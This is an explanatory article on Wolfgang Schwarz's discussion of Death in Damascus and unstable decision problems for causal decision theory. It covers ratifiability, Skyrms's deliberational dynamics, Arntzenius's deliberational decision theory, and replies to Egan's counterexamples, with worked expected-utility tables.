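# Wolfgang Schwarz on Death in Damascus and causal decision theory

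## The problem and how Schwarz's textbook presents it

Death in Damascus is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose in light of her beliefs and aims. A man must spend tomorrow in one of two cities. Death has already predicted, with great accuracy, which city the man will pick, and will be there. If the man leans towards one city, that is evidence that Death will be there, which gives him a reason to prefer the other. The problem is especially awkward for causal decision theory, one of the two main accounts of rational choice, because neither city seems to be a rational choice under that theory.

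Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, sets out the problem in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a free online textbook that grew out of his course notes. He wrote the first draft in four months for a combined honours and master's course, and announced it in a blog post from around 2017, *Decision theory notes*. He has since revised the book, and a later post, *Revised decision theory notes*, mentions "lots of small improvements".

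### Two ways to compute expected utility

Decision theorists usually write a choice as a table. The rows are the acts open to the agent, the columns are the possible states of the world, and each cell holds the outcome of an act in a state. The table also includes utilities, which measure how strongly the agent wants or dislikes an outcome, and credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1.

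In the opening chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone finds a mushroom and has credence 0.8 that it is a tasty paddy straw and 0.2 that it is a poisonous death cap. Eating it has utility +1 in the first case and −100 in the second, while leaving it means staying hungry, with utility −1 either way. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by the credences. For eating, that is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, and for leaving the mushroom it is −1. Schwarz's central assumption, which he calls the MEU Principle, is that rational agents maximise expected utility. So the finder should leave the mushroom, even though it is probably harmless.

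The calculation only makes sense if the states are independent of the acts. Schwarz gives the example of a student who draws up a table with the states "will pass" and "won't pass". Not studying comes out better in both columns because it is more fun, but the table leaves out how studying makes a pass more likely. Everyone agrees that the student has made a mistake, but independence can be understood in two ways, which lead to two theories.

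Causal decision theory (CDT) requires states that the act does not causally influence. The agent weights each outcome by her plain credence in the state:

EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Here Cr(S₁) is her credence in the first state, and U(O₁) is the utility of what act A leads to in that state. Evidential decision theory (EDT) requires states that are probabilistically independent of the act, which means that learning she performs the act would not change her credence in them. Any sufficiently detailed set of states gives the same result if Cr(S₁) is replaced with Cr(S₁/A), her credence in S₁ conditional on performing A.

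Newcomb's Problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, separates the two. An agent may take either a closed blue box alone or both the blue box and a transparent box that holds £1,000. Last night a demon scanned her brain and predicted her choice. The blue box contains £1,000,000 if the demon predicted that she would take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose she is 95 per cent confident that the prediction is right, and cares only about money. Conditional on taking only the blue box, she can expect 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and conditional on taking both, 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. Under EDT, she should therefore take only the blue box.

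Under CDT she should take both. Her choice cannot change what the demon did last night, and whatever is in the blue box, taking both gets her £1,000 more. Schwarz also imagines a friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants the best for her. The friend would advise taking both whether the box was full or empty, so she can follow the advice without hearing it. Defenders of EDT answer that people who take one box nearly always end up richer. Schwarz reports no consensus after more than fifty years of debate.

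Newcomb's Problem is easy for a causal decision theorist in one respect, because her ranking of the options stays the same as she deliberates. As she makes up her mind to take both boxes, she should become more confident that the blue box is empty. But if p is her credence that the million is there, taking one box is worth £1,000,000 × p and taking both is worth exactly £1,000 more, whatever p is. In section 9.5 of the textbook, Schwarz turns to problems in which changes in credence during deliberation do alter the ranking.

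### Three boxes

The first example has a red, a green and a transparent box, and the agent may take exactly one. A demon with great predictive powers has filled them according to her prediction:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Take green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Take transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent starts with equal credence in the three predictions and her utility is proportional to money, red is worth about £103.33 to her, and green and transparent are worth £100 each. So she is inclined to take red. But this inclination is evidence that the demon predicted red, and once she is confident of that, green is the better box and she should reconsider. Schwarz then sets an exercise, with no answer given in the chapter: "Can you see where this process of deliberation will end?"

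Suppose that the agent treats the demon as infallible and always switches to the box that looks best. If she first settles on red, she is certain that the demon predicted red, which makes green worth £130 and red £120, so she switches to green. Now she is certain that the demon predicted green, which makes green worth £70, red £90 and transparent £100, so she switches to transparent. Once she has settled on transparent, every box is worth £100, so she has no reason to switch and her deliberation ends. Most readers will probably also choose transparent.

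Two terms that Schwarz does not use in the chapter help to describe the result. An option is *ratifiable* if it maximises causal expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Red is not ratifiable, because green is better on the supposition that she takes red. Nor is green, because both of the others are better on the supposition that she takes green. Transparent is ratifiable, though it only ties for best. Being decided on transparent is also an *equilibrium*, meaning a state of decision or indecision that gives the agent no reason to move to another.

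There is another equilibrium, which Schwarz does not mention in the chapter but which follows from his matrix. Assume that the agent's credences about the prediction match her inclinations, so that someone who is two-thirds inclined to red has credence 2/3 that the demon predicted red. Let her be two-thirds inclined to red and one-third to green. Then:

- Red is worth 2/3 × £120 + 1/3 × £90 = £110.
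- Green is worth 2/3 × £130 + 1/3 × £70 = £110.
- Transparent is worth £100.

Red and green are tied and transparent is worse, so she has no reason to shift her inclinations, and her indecision is stable.

An agent who moves in small steps gets to this second equilibrium from the textbook's starting point. Write r and g for her credences that the demon predicted red and green. Red is then worth 100 + 20r − 10g pounds, green 100 + 30r − 30g, and transparent always 100. Green is worth more than red when r is more than twice g. She starts equally inclined to all three options and moves gradually towards red while it looks best. When she is half inclined to red and a quarter to each of the others, red and green are both worth £107.50. If she then leans further towards red, green looks better, and if she leans too far towards green, red looks better again. Both stay well ahead of transparent,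 so her inclination to transparent keeps shrinking, and she approaches two-thirds red and one-third green.

The transparent box is less stable by comparison. An agent who is 98 per cent inclined to it, with 1 per cent each on red and green, values red at £100.10 and the other two at £100. If she adjusts her inclinations in small steps, she will move towards red. She stays with transparent only if her remaining inclination to green is at least twice her remaining inclination to red. For the same reason, someone who begins more than twice as inclined to green as to red ends up with the transparent box even if she moves slowly.

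So the exercise has no single answer until one says how beliefs change during deliberation. The MEU Principle does not settle this, since it only ranks the acts for given credences. Changing beliefs in small steps seems the more reasonable model of someone who is still deliberating. If she finds that red is £3.33 better than its rivals but still has more thinking to do, she is hardly justified in being certain that she will take it. Schwarz's wording has moved in this direction. In what is apparently an earlier version of the chapter, *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent "decides" to take the red box, whereas in the current web version she is only "inclined" to. Even there, he immediately adds that she should become confident that the demon predicted red.

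This back-and-forth does not arise under EDT. The evidential decision theorist evaluates each box conditional on taking it, which with an infallible demon gives £120 for red, £70 for green and £100 for transparent. She therefore takes red. Leaning towards red gives her no reason to reconsider, because these figures already take into account the evidence her choice would provide.

### Death in Damascus

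In Schwarz's second example, unlike the one with three boxes, a causal decision theorist has no act to settle on. A man meets Death at a market in Damascus, and Death, looking surprised, tells him "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees through the night to Aleppo, where he finds Death waiting. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

Schwarz asks the reader to take the man's place just after the first meeting. Death has predicted where the man will be tomorrow, and nothing the man does now has any effect on that prediction. The chapter gives no utilities. With −10 for death and 0 for survival, the matrix is:

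| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go to Aleppo | −10 | 0 |
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | −10 |

Everything depends on the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo. If it is above one half, he does better to stay in Damascus, and if it is below one half, he does better to go. Suppose he thinks that Death predicts correctly nine times out of ten, whichever city he picks. His inclinations then fix his credence about Death, and with it the expected utilities:

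| Inclination to go to Aleppo | Credence that Death is in Aleppo | Aleppo | Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.90 | −9 | −1 |
| 70% | 0.66 | −6.6 | −3.4 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −5 | −5 |
| 0% | 0.10 | −1 | −9 |

If the man chooses Aleppo, he should be confident that Death will be there, so staying in Damascus has the higher expected utility. If he chooses Damascus, the same reasoning favours Aleppo. Neither of his two acts is ratifiable. This makes Death in Damascus an *unstable decision problem* in the strict sense, one in which leaning towards any act makes another look better. (The three boxes, which Schwarz puts under the same heading, fall just short of this, because no other act looks better to an agent who is fully decided on the transparent box.) The difficulty doesn't arise under EDT, because each city has an expected utility of −9 conditional on going there, so the man may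 pick either.

The argument that CDT rules out both cities depends on an easily overlooked premise, that a rational choice must still look best in light of the evidence that the choice itself provides. Without this premise, the man could apply the MEU Principle just once, with the credences he has before he starts to deliberate. If his credence that Death will be in Aleppo were 0.4, Aleppo would have an expected utility of −4 and Damascus −6, so he would go to Aleppo. There is a good case for the premise. The man knows before he sets off what his leaning towards Aleppo indicates, and if he ignored it, he would be acting on beliefs he no longer has. But the premise goes beyond the formula for causal expected utility, and a defender of CDT could reject it.

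In the textbook, Schwarz does not take up that option or any other. He observes that the man has only these two acts to choose from and ends the discussion by asking, "How can both of them be wrong?" What appears to be an earlier version of the chapter ends with the same question. For further reading, he cites Frank Arntzenius's 2008 paper "No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory", which develops a version of CDT around equilibria of deliberation. Elsewhere, Schwarz has argued that a rational agent in the man's position ends deliberation undecided, which corresponds to the row in the table above where both cities are worth −5.

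### Mixed strategies in the chapter on games

The next chapter of *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* covers a closely related problem, though it does not mention Death in Damascus. Game theorists study choices whose outcomes depend on what other agents choose. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of acts, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own act. Rock–Paper–Scissors has no Nash equilibrium if each player has to pick one of the three moves. The standard remedy is a mixed strategy, in which a player leaves the choice to a chance device such as a die. If both players give each move a probability of one third, neither can gain by switching. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. Schwarz points out that the proof assumes that randomising itself makes players neither better nor worse off.

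One can treat the man and Death as players in a game of this sort, where Death wants to be in the same city as the man and the man wants to avoid that. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to randomise evenly. Randomising helps the man if he has a coin and Death cannot foresee how it will land. Once he has resolved to toss it, his credence that Death is in Aleppo is one half, so tossing and going to either city all have an expected utility of −5, which makes tossing ratifiable. But the story gives him no such coin. And if Death can foresee the toss nine times out of ten, following the coin has an expected utility of −9, and he would do better to pick a city outright.

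The chapter's last section, on evolution, comes closer to the small steps of the three-box case. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. If one swerves and the other goes straight, the one who swerves gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. When nearly everyone in a population swerves, going straight does better and spreads, and the reverse happens when nearly everyone goes straight. Schwarz concludes that evolution leads to a mixture. With these payoffs, the two types do equally well when nine tenths of the population swerve. The man's inclinations change in a similar way, because each city becomes less attractive as he becomes more inclined to go there, and small adjustments take him to an even split. But he has to be in one city or the other tomorrow, whereas the population can remain a mixture indefinitely.

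## From ratifiability to indecision, 1978 to 2015

Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought Death in Damascus into decision theory in 1978, in "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility", one of the first statements of CDT. They defined an act's expected utility using the agent's credences in conditionals about what would happen if she performed it. In their version of the case, Death works from an appointment book, compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in. The instability was therefore known almost as soon as CDT was, and a general remedy followed in the early 1980s.

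### Choosing only ratifiable options

The remedy came from a philosopher who was trying to repair EDT. Richard Jeffrey had set out an evidential theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), but examples like Newcomb's Problem convinced him that it sometimes picks the wrong act. In the second edition, of 1983, he added the requirement that a choice be ratifiable, but he gave no formal definition. Brian Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, argued that only one makes sense. Let U(B|A) be the causal expected utility that act B would have if the agent learned that she was going to perform A. Then A is ratifiable just in case

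U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every available act B.

In Newcomb's Problem with a prediction that is 95 per cent reliable, if the agent supposes that she takes only the blue box, that act is worth £950,000 and taking both is worth £951,000. If she supposes that she takes both, taking only the blue box is worth £50,000 and taking both is worth £51,000. So only taking both is ratifiable, and this is also the act that causal decision theory recommends. U(A|A) is the number that EDT assigns to A, and Jeffrey could hope to get the right answer using largely evidential notions. But Skyrms pointed out that one first has to separate the acts from the states they do not influence, which takes causal judgment, and anyone who has done that can simply maximise causal expected utility.

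Causal decision theorists had a different use for the requirement. Their formula ranks acts by the agent's current credences, including any she will give up as soon as she acts on the ranking. In *Back to ratificationism?*, a 2014 blog post, Schwarz describes two ways of adding a ratifiability rule to CDT. The agent might choose a ratifiable option with the highest expected utility by her present credences, or one with the highest self-conditional expected utility, U(A|A) in the notation above.

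Schwarz tests these rules on two examples, (I) and (II). In (I), an agent may open either a black box or a white box and keep what is inside. A perfect or almost perfect predictor filled the boxes yesterday. In (II), the agent may also open neither box and get one cent.

| | Predicted black | Predicted white | Predicted neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
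| Open neither | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |

Example (I) consists of the first two rows and columns. Neither option is ratifiable. If the agent opens the white box, it almost certainly holds one dollar and the black box a thousand. If she opens the black box, it holds two dollars and the white box a million. So neither version of the rule selects an option, as in Death in Damascus. Schwarz finds this unattractive but not fatal, since every existing formulation of decision theory fails to select an option in some cases, such as when expected utilities are undefined.

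He regards example (II) as more serious and credits the objection behind it to a 1984 book by Skyrms. Opening neither box is ratifiable because, if we suppose the agent does this, both boxes are empty and the most she can get is one cent. It is the only ratifiable option, so both versions of the rule require it. Yet an agent who opens a box can be sure of at least a dollar if the predictor is right.

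An agent who is already certain that she will open neither box makes no mistake by causal standards, since she believes that the boxes are empty. But it is hard to justify how she became certain. If she were evenly split between the two boxes, with almost no inclination to leave them shut, she would value the white box at about half a million dollars and would have no reason to move towards opening neither for a cent. The ratifiability rule applies only to possible end points of deliberation and doesn't take into account whether the agent has any reason to reach them.

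### Skyrms's deliberational dynamics

Skyrms's alternative, developed most fully in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, is a deliberational dynamics. The agent starts in a state of indecision, which Skyrms represents by a probability for each act. She computes the expected utilities of the acts, shifts her probabilities somewhat towards those that look better, adjusts her beliefs about the world to match, and recomputes the expected utilities.

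One of his rules for the shift is the Nash dynamics, based on a construction from Nash's proof about equilibria in games. Schwarz implemented it in *Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator signed with his screen name, wo, which has Death in Damascus among its examples. Let P(A) be the agent's present probability for act A. Each round then has three steps:

1. Compute the value of the status quo, V, as the average of the acts' expected utilities weighted by P.
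2. Compute the *covetability* of each act, Cov(A). This is EU(A) − V if the act is better than the status quo, and 0 if it is not.
3. Replace P(A) with P′(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + the sum of all covetabilities).

The constant k controls the speed. Eric Pacuit's lecture slides *Models of Strategic Reasoning* give the same rule and call k the "index of caution", because a higher k makes the steps smaller.

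Suppose the man in Damascus is 80 per cent inclined to go to Aleppo, the utilities and Death's accuracy are as before, and k is 10. The man's credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Aleppo is therefore worth −7.4 and Damascus −2.6, and the status quo is worth 0.8 × (−7.4) + 0.2 × (−2.6) = −6.44. Damascus beats this by 3.84, while Aleppo is worse than the status quo and has covetability 0. The new probability of Aleppo is (10 × 0.8) / (10 + 3.84), or about 57.8 per cent. A second round takes it to 53.9 per cent:

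| Rounds completed | Inclination to Aleppo | Aleppo | Damascus | Status quo | Covetability of Damascus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80% | −7.40 | −2.60 | −6.44 | 3.84 |
| 1 | 57.8% | −5.62 | −4.38 | −5.10 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 53.9% | −5.31 | −4.69 | −5.02 | 0.34 |

The steps get smaller as the man approaches an even split, where neither city is covetable. With k = 1 he would never get there, but would keep swinging, from 80 per cent to about 17, then to about 85, and so on. Schwarz therefore advises users of his simulator to raise k if they do not reach an equilibrium. k has no natural value, since doubling all the utilities has the same effect as halving k.

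Much of the theory does not depend on this choice. In *Dynamic Deliberation*, a discussion of Skyrms's book, William Harper (1993) lists the two conditions that Skyrms places on a rule that "seeks the good". It must raise the probability of an act only if the act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all better acts. As long as beliefs change continuously, all such rules have the same equilibria, though they can differ in which equilibrium an agent reaches and how fast.

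In example (I), an evenly undecided agent values the white box at $500,000.50 and the black box at $501, so she begins to lean towards white. That makes it less likely that the predictor put a million there. If the predictor is perfect and b is the agent's inclination to black, the boxes are worth, in dollars:

- black: 2b + 1,000(1 − b) = 1,000 − 998b
- white: 1,000,000b + (1 − b) = 1 + 999,999b

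The two boxes have equal expected value when b, the probability of choosing black, is 999/1,000,997, or just under 0.1 per cent. Deliberation therefore ends with the agent about 99.9 per cent inclined to white and 0.1 per cent to black, and each box is worth about $999. This equilibrium is stable because a shift towards either box makes the other look better. Almost every starting point in example (II) leads to it. Deliberation ends in opening neither box only if the agent starts out almost certain of doing so, with less than about one chance in 100,000 of choosing white and one in 100 million of choosing black.

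### Schwarz's reservations

Schwarz likes this picture and thinks its verdicts are nearly always satisfactory, but he raises two doubts in *Back to ratificationism?*. One is about how the agent's beliefs change. When she finds out that the white box has the higher expected utility, why is it rational for her to become very slightly more confident that she will open it, and how should her other credences change? Skyrms tentatively uses a form of Jeffrey's rule, which changes the probabilities of the acts but keeps fixed the credences in the states conditional on each act. The Damascus calculation above followed this rule by holding Death's accuracy at 90 per cent throughout. Schwarz reports that the method can give implausible results in more complicated problems.

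Harper found a related difficulty in games where each player also works out how the other is deliberating. In one example, he tried to find fixed conditional probabilities that would produce two successive stages of Skyrms's dynamics, but one of these probabilities would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Each player in such games learns about the other from more than their own inclinations, so a rule based only on those inclinations cannot describe what the players do.

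The other doubt is that an agent can end up in a poor equilibrium. Schwarz concedes that the starting point that leads to the one-cent equilibrium in example (II) is far-fetched, but he adds that in other problems even an agent who begins evenly divided between her options reaches an inferior equilibrium. In one such case, from Harper's article, a player can take a safe 0.6 or make one of two risky moves whose payoffs depend on a second player. If both players start evenly divided, each risky move is worth 0.5, so the first player drifts to the safe option. Harper argues that two rational players would instead coordinate on the outcome that gives the first player 1. Schwarz thinks that agents who "look and leap", going straight to the best equilibrium, generally do better than those who move in small steps. But he acknowledges that the leap, unlike each of Skyrms's small steps, is not a response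 to evidence.

### Why remain undecided?

Some critics object that Skyrms's dynamics does not always select an act. Schwarz replies that indecision is the right attitude in examples (I) and (II). In (I), an evidential decision theorist reasons that the white box will almost certainly get her one dollar and the black box two, so she opens the black box. She does this even though she is almost certain, correctly, that the white box contains a million dollars. She also knows that her choice has no influence on the contents, and that an adviser who had looked inside would tell her to open the white box. Deciding on white is no better, because an agent who does so knows that she would get far more from black. Schwarz concludes that neither decision is rational, so the agent ought to remain undecided.

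Schwarz does not expect this to persuade anyone who takes one box in Newcomb's Problem. Such a person has already decided that the advice of the friend who has seen inside the blue box does not matter, and if it does not matter there, neither does it in example (I). He claims only that the two choices are equally irrational, so those who reject EDT because of Newcomb's Problem should also reject its verdict in example (I).

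An evidentialist could exploit a difference between Newcomb's Problem and example (I). In Newcomb's Problem, the friend would give the same advice whatever is in the box, so a causal decision theorist can follow it and be content. In example (I), the advice depends on the contents, and any agent who has made up her mind can foresee that the friend would advise against her choice. The appeal to the friend's advice counts against each decision without recommending an alternative.

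The undecided agent also usually gets far less than her average of $999. If her indecision is resolved independently of the prediction, she opens the white box and finds one dollar in about 99.8 per cent of cases. The rest of the average comes almost entirely from the one case in a thousand where she opens the white box and finds a million. An evidentialist who leaves with two dollars will therefore usually have a dollar more than she does. This is no objection if utility is proportional to money, as the example assumes, but it may explain why the answer feels strange.

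Skyrms did not insist on indecision in his 1990 article. He discusses a "mean demon" who takes 50 units of utility from the agent if she does the first of two acts as predicted, and 100 if she does the second as predicted. She loses nothing if the prediction is wrong. Neither act is ratifiable, and the two are equally good only when the agent has credence 2/3 that the demon predicted the first. According to Skyrms, a deliberator who foresees this may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act that looks best now, even if she expects to regret it. Schwarz's answer is more demanding because the agent must keep taking her own inclinations into account throughout deliberation.

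### Indecision as something to choose

Up to this point the options have been ordinary acts, such as opening a box. In the second half of *Back to ratificationism?*, Schwarz considers the view that an agent really chooses between decisions, which he credits to Paul Weirich, Jordan Howard Sobel and Brian Hedden. In his example, a man in Damascus who decides to go to Aleppo will have to hire a horse, pack some clothes and tell his friends, and he may never arrive. If he imagines only that he goes to Aleppo, he leaves out the chance of not arriving, and perhaps also the need to hire a horse. So he should ask what would happen if he decided to go.

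If options are mental states of this kind, it is natural to count states of indecision among them. Schwarz represents these as probabilistic mixtures of decisions, so the agent always has every mixture available, as players in game theory do when they may randomise. Both objections to the ratifiability rule then disappear. Example (I) has exactly one ratifiable option, being 99.9 per cent inclined to white. Example (II) has two, opening neither box, with a self-conditional expected utility of one cent, and the same state of indecision, with one of about $999. A rule to pick the ratifiable option with the highest self-conditional expected utility selects indecision, and the agent does not have to go through Skyrms's small steps.

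The rule also resolves the textbook's exercise with the red, green and transparent boxes. Wherever deliberation starts, it should end with the agent two-thirds inclined to red and one-third to green, because that state is worth £110 and settling on transparent is worth £100.

Schwarz liked the result so much that he counted it as a further reason to treat decisions and indecision as the options. Like most philosophers, he had previously thought that an agent either can randomise or cannot, and that the convenience of assuming she can is no evidence that she can. Now he was "tempted to think" that mixtures are always available to an ideal decision-maker by design. He was not entirely convinced, and asked what the agent should do if someone severely punishes indecision, or if she dislikes leaving things open. By 2021 he agreed with a commenter on his blog that indecision is not a further option,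 though it may still be the solution to a decision problem.

His preference for the best equilibrium has lasted longer. In *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, a 2021 post, he distinguishes three views about which equilibria are acceptable: all of them, only those an agent could reach by a suitable process of deliberation, or only the best. He prefers the last.

This is a problem for a causal decision theorist, as another of Skyrms's examples shows, although he uses it for a different purpose. A "nice demon" rewards the agent if she does what he predicted, with 1 unit for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. Suppose the agent starts with credence 0.9 that the demon predicted the first act. Given that credence, the first act has an expected value of 0.9 and the second 0.2, and Skyrms's dynamics leads her to the first. The rule that favours the best equilibrium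 requires the second. But her only reason to think that the demon predicted the second act would be that she had decided on it, and causal decision theorists object to EDT for valuing decisions as good news. Example (II) avoids the conflict because the best equilibrium there also looks better at the outset on any sensible credences.

### Two accounts of being undecided

Frank Arntzenius's *No Regrets* (2007, listed in Schwarz's textbook under its 2008 print date) gives a more modest account of what it is to be 99.9 per cent inclined to open a box. Arntzenius starts from the principle that a choice is not rational if the person making it can already tell that she will come to regret it. He argues that EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's Problem, since someone who takes one box knows that she will wish she had taken both as soon as she sees the contents, whatever they are. Standard CDT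 violates it in unstable decision problems, where the agent regrets any decision as soon as she has made it. He therefore adopts Skyrms's equilibria and calls the result deliberational decision theory.

Arntzenius holds that being undecided at the end of deliberation is the same thing as having certain credences about what one will do. If there are finitely many acts and states, and the rule for changing credences is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one set of credences is in equilibrium. He regards the step-by-step process as only an aid to seeing this. An ideally rational person would never have the wrong credences, so she is always in equilibrium, and no other equilibrium is better than hers. This removes Schwarz's question about why each small change of belief is rational, but only because the account no longer describes someone who is still making up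 her mind.

On this account, decision theory evaluates only credences about acts and not the acts themselves, a consequence Arntzenius himself calls odd. He accepts it because he finds the obvious alternative worse, which is for the agent to set the odds on a chance device and let it choose. People rarely have such a device, and he doubts that there is one in "some convenient part of one's brain". An agent who did have one would face a different problem, with infinitely many settings to choose from. Benjamin Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many of the cases at issue Arntzenius's proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities.

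In *Lost memories and useless coins* (2015), Schwarz assumed something close to the alternative that Arntzenius rejects. The paper is about the absentminded driver, who has to leave the motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether he has passed the first. Schwarz later described indecision as a distinctive psychological state. Because the agent has no reason to favour either act, a chancy process below the level of conscious reasoning selects one. On this view, she fully controls how inclined she is to each act, but has only probabilistic control over what her body then does.

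In *Decision problems without equilibria*, also from 2021, Schwarz explains why he wants more than credences. He writes that decision theory should link an agent's beliefs and desires to her behaviour, and ideally amount to instructions for building an ideal agent. If the man in Damascus merely ends up with credence one half in each city, the instructions don't cover what he does next. On Schwarz's account, the man's indecision causes him to go or to stay, with a chance of one half each. Resolving indecision is therefore a real process, which a sufficiently good predictor might foresee.

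## Egan's counterexamples and the replies to them, 2007 to 2021

Few people have a firm view about which city the man in Damascus should pick, so leaving him undecided hardly conflicts with intuition. In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (drafted in 2005, published in 2007), Andy Egan described unstable decision problems in which most people firmly believe that the act CDT seems to recommend is irrational.

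Egan had himself accepted CDT because of cases like the Smoking Lesion. In this case, Susan would enjoy smoking, and smoking does not cause cancer, but she may have a condition that causes both smoking and cancer. Under EDT she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the condition. That seems irrational, so EDT must be false. Egan's argument against CDT has the same form.

In Psychopath Button, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live among them than die, and he is quite confident that only a psychopath would press. Pressing cannot turn him into a psychopath, so if he starts out confident that he is not one, pressing has the higher causal expected utility.

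In Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Her utility is 10 if she shoots and hits, −10 if she shoots and misses, and 0 if she does not shoot. She has trained well and thinks that a shot would probably hit. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim, and most people who shoot have it. Egan gives only rough credences, so suppose that Mary's credence that a shot would hit is 0.2 conditional on her shooting and 0.9 conditional on her not shooting. If she is 10 per cent inclined to shoot, her overall credence that a shot would hit is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83. Shooting then has an expected utility of 0.83 × 10 + 0.17 × (−10) = 6.6, and not shooting has 0. But conditional on her shooting, the expected utility of shooting is only 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6.

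Egan holds that, in a choice between two options like these, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. He argues that CDT endorses doing so and is therefore false. He reports that some people lack a clear intuition about Murder Lesion but that nearly everyone thinks Paul should not press, and one successful case is enough for his argument. He has no theory to replace CDT.

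### Taking one's own deliberation into account

Mary can be so confident of her aim only because she does not expect to shoot. As she begins to favour shooting, she gets evidence that she has the lesion. In "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory" (2012), James Joyce replied to Egan that Mary must use this evidence. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, traces the reply to a requirement that Joyce calls Full Information, which says that an agent must take in any relevant information freely available to her before deciding. Mary's changing inclinations keep giving her such information until she reaches an equilibrium. With the numbers above, that happens when she is about 57 per cent inclined to shoot. Her credence that a shot would hit is then one half, and both acts are worth 0. Joyce holds that Mary is in a position to choose only in this state,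 and that she may then pick either act.

Armendt defends CDT with fewer assumptions. In his view, CDT's evaluation of the options depends at every moment on the agent's current credences, whether or not she is in equilibrium. Shooting is better by Mary's initial credences, refraining is better once she expects to shoot, and each evaluation is correct when she makes it. Armendt argues that Egan mistakenly applies the first evaluation to a decision she makes later, after her beliefs have changed. Egan describes CDT as "holding fixed our initial views" about causal structure, and Armendt would replace "initial" with "current".

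Armendt also proposes that shooting seems irrational because readers stop after one step of deliberation, in which they see that a person who prefers to shoot probably has the lesion. Another step would make shooting look better again, because a person who refrains probably lacks the lesion. Joyce suggests instead that framing and loss aversion may be responsible.

The two defences differ about an agent who runs out of time. If Mary has to act before she has reflected on her inclinations, Armendt says she should shoot, and he does not find this counterintuitive given what she believes. Full Information does not cover cases where deliberating has drawbacks, though Armendt thinks Joyce would agree that it can then be rational to act early. Armendt recommends a shortcut for agents who do have time. They can "just pick", since they know that deliberation would end in a tie.

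### No one can confidently expect to press

*CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, Schwarz's 2021 post, responds to a chapter of Arif Ahmed's defense of EDT, *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). Schwarz calls Egan's case "Psycho Button" and asks whether a rational agent could be in it as described. If pressing is rational and Paul knows he is rational, then he knows he will press, and he cannot remain confident that he is not a psychopath. The description only fits someone who believes he is irrational, and it is unclear how norms of ideal rationality apply to him. Schwarz compares Paul to a person who never makes a mistake in finding prime factors but falsely believes that she often does, and asks how confident she should be in a result she has just computed.

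A later treatment of the case shows how much the initial recommendation depends on Paul's expectations about himself. In *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, Solomon (2025) gives Paul an initial credence of 0.05 that he is a psychopath, with a credence of 0.9 conditional on pressing and 0.05 conditional on refraining. These figures are consistent only if Paul is certain that he will not press, and he would lose that certainty by deciding to press.

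Schwarz's other point does not require Paul to know that he is rational. It is enough that his beliefs respond to his own deliberation. One can perhaps imagine an agent who learns what he has decided only by watching what he does, but real people are not like that, and Schwarz doubts that ideally rational agents are. His version of the case has these utilities:

| | Psychopath | Not a psychopath |
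| --- | --- | --- |
| Press | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Let x be Paul's inclination to press, and suppose that his credence that he is a psychopath always equals x. Pressing is then worth −90x + 10(1 − x) = 10 − 100x, and doing nothing is always worth 0.

| Inclination to press | Value of pressing |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | −40 |
| 100% | −90 |

Doing nothing is better by 90 units if Paul decides to press, and pressing is better by 10 if he decides against it. The only equilibrium is to be 10 per cent inclined to press and 90 per cent inclined to do nothing. Schwarz concludes that the primary task of decision theory is to recommend a state of decision or indecision. In almost every realistic problem, that state is a decision, and one can speak as if the theory recommended the act. In Egan's cases the state is one of indecision, so CDT recommends neither act.

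The table also shows a difficulty for Armendt's shortcut. In an asymmetric problem, how an agent expects to break a tie affects whether the acts are tied. If Paul expects to pick as if by tossing a fair coin, he should be 50 per cent confident that he will press. Pressing is then worth −40, so the acts are not tied. They are tied only if he is already 90 per cent confident that he will do nothing.

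### Ahmed's second button

Ahmed's view of Egan's cases changed less than how he used them. In *Smokers and psychos* (2010), he argued that they add nothing to whatever case Newcomb's Problem makes against CDT. In *Push the Button* (2012), he argued that anyone who trusts intuition about one such case must accept intransitive preferences in another. He found such preferences untenable and concluded that the cases do not refute CDT. By 2014 he was arguing against CDT, and he used a comparison of three choices to show that its defenders are committed to pressing the button.

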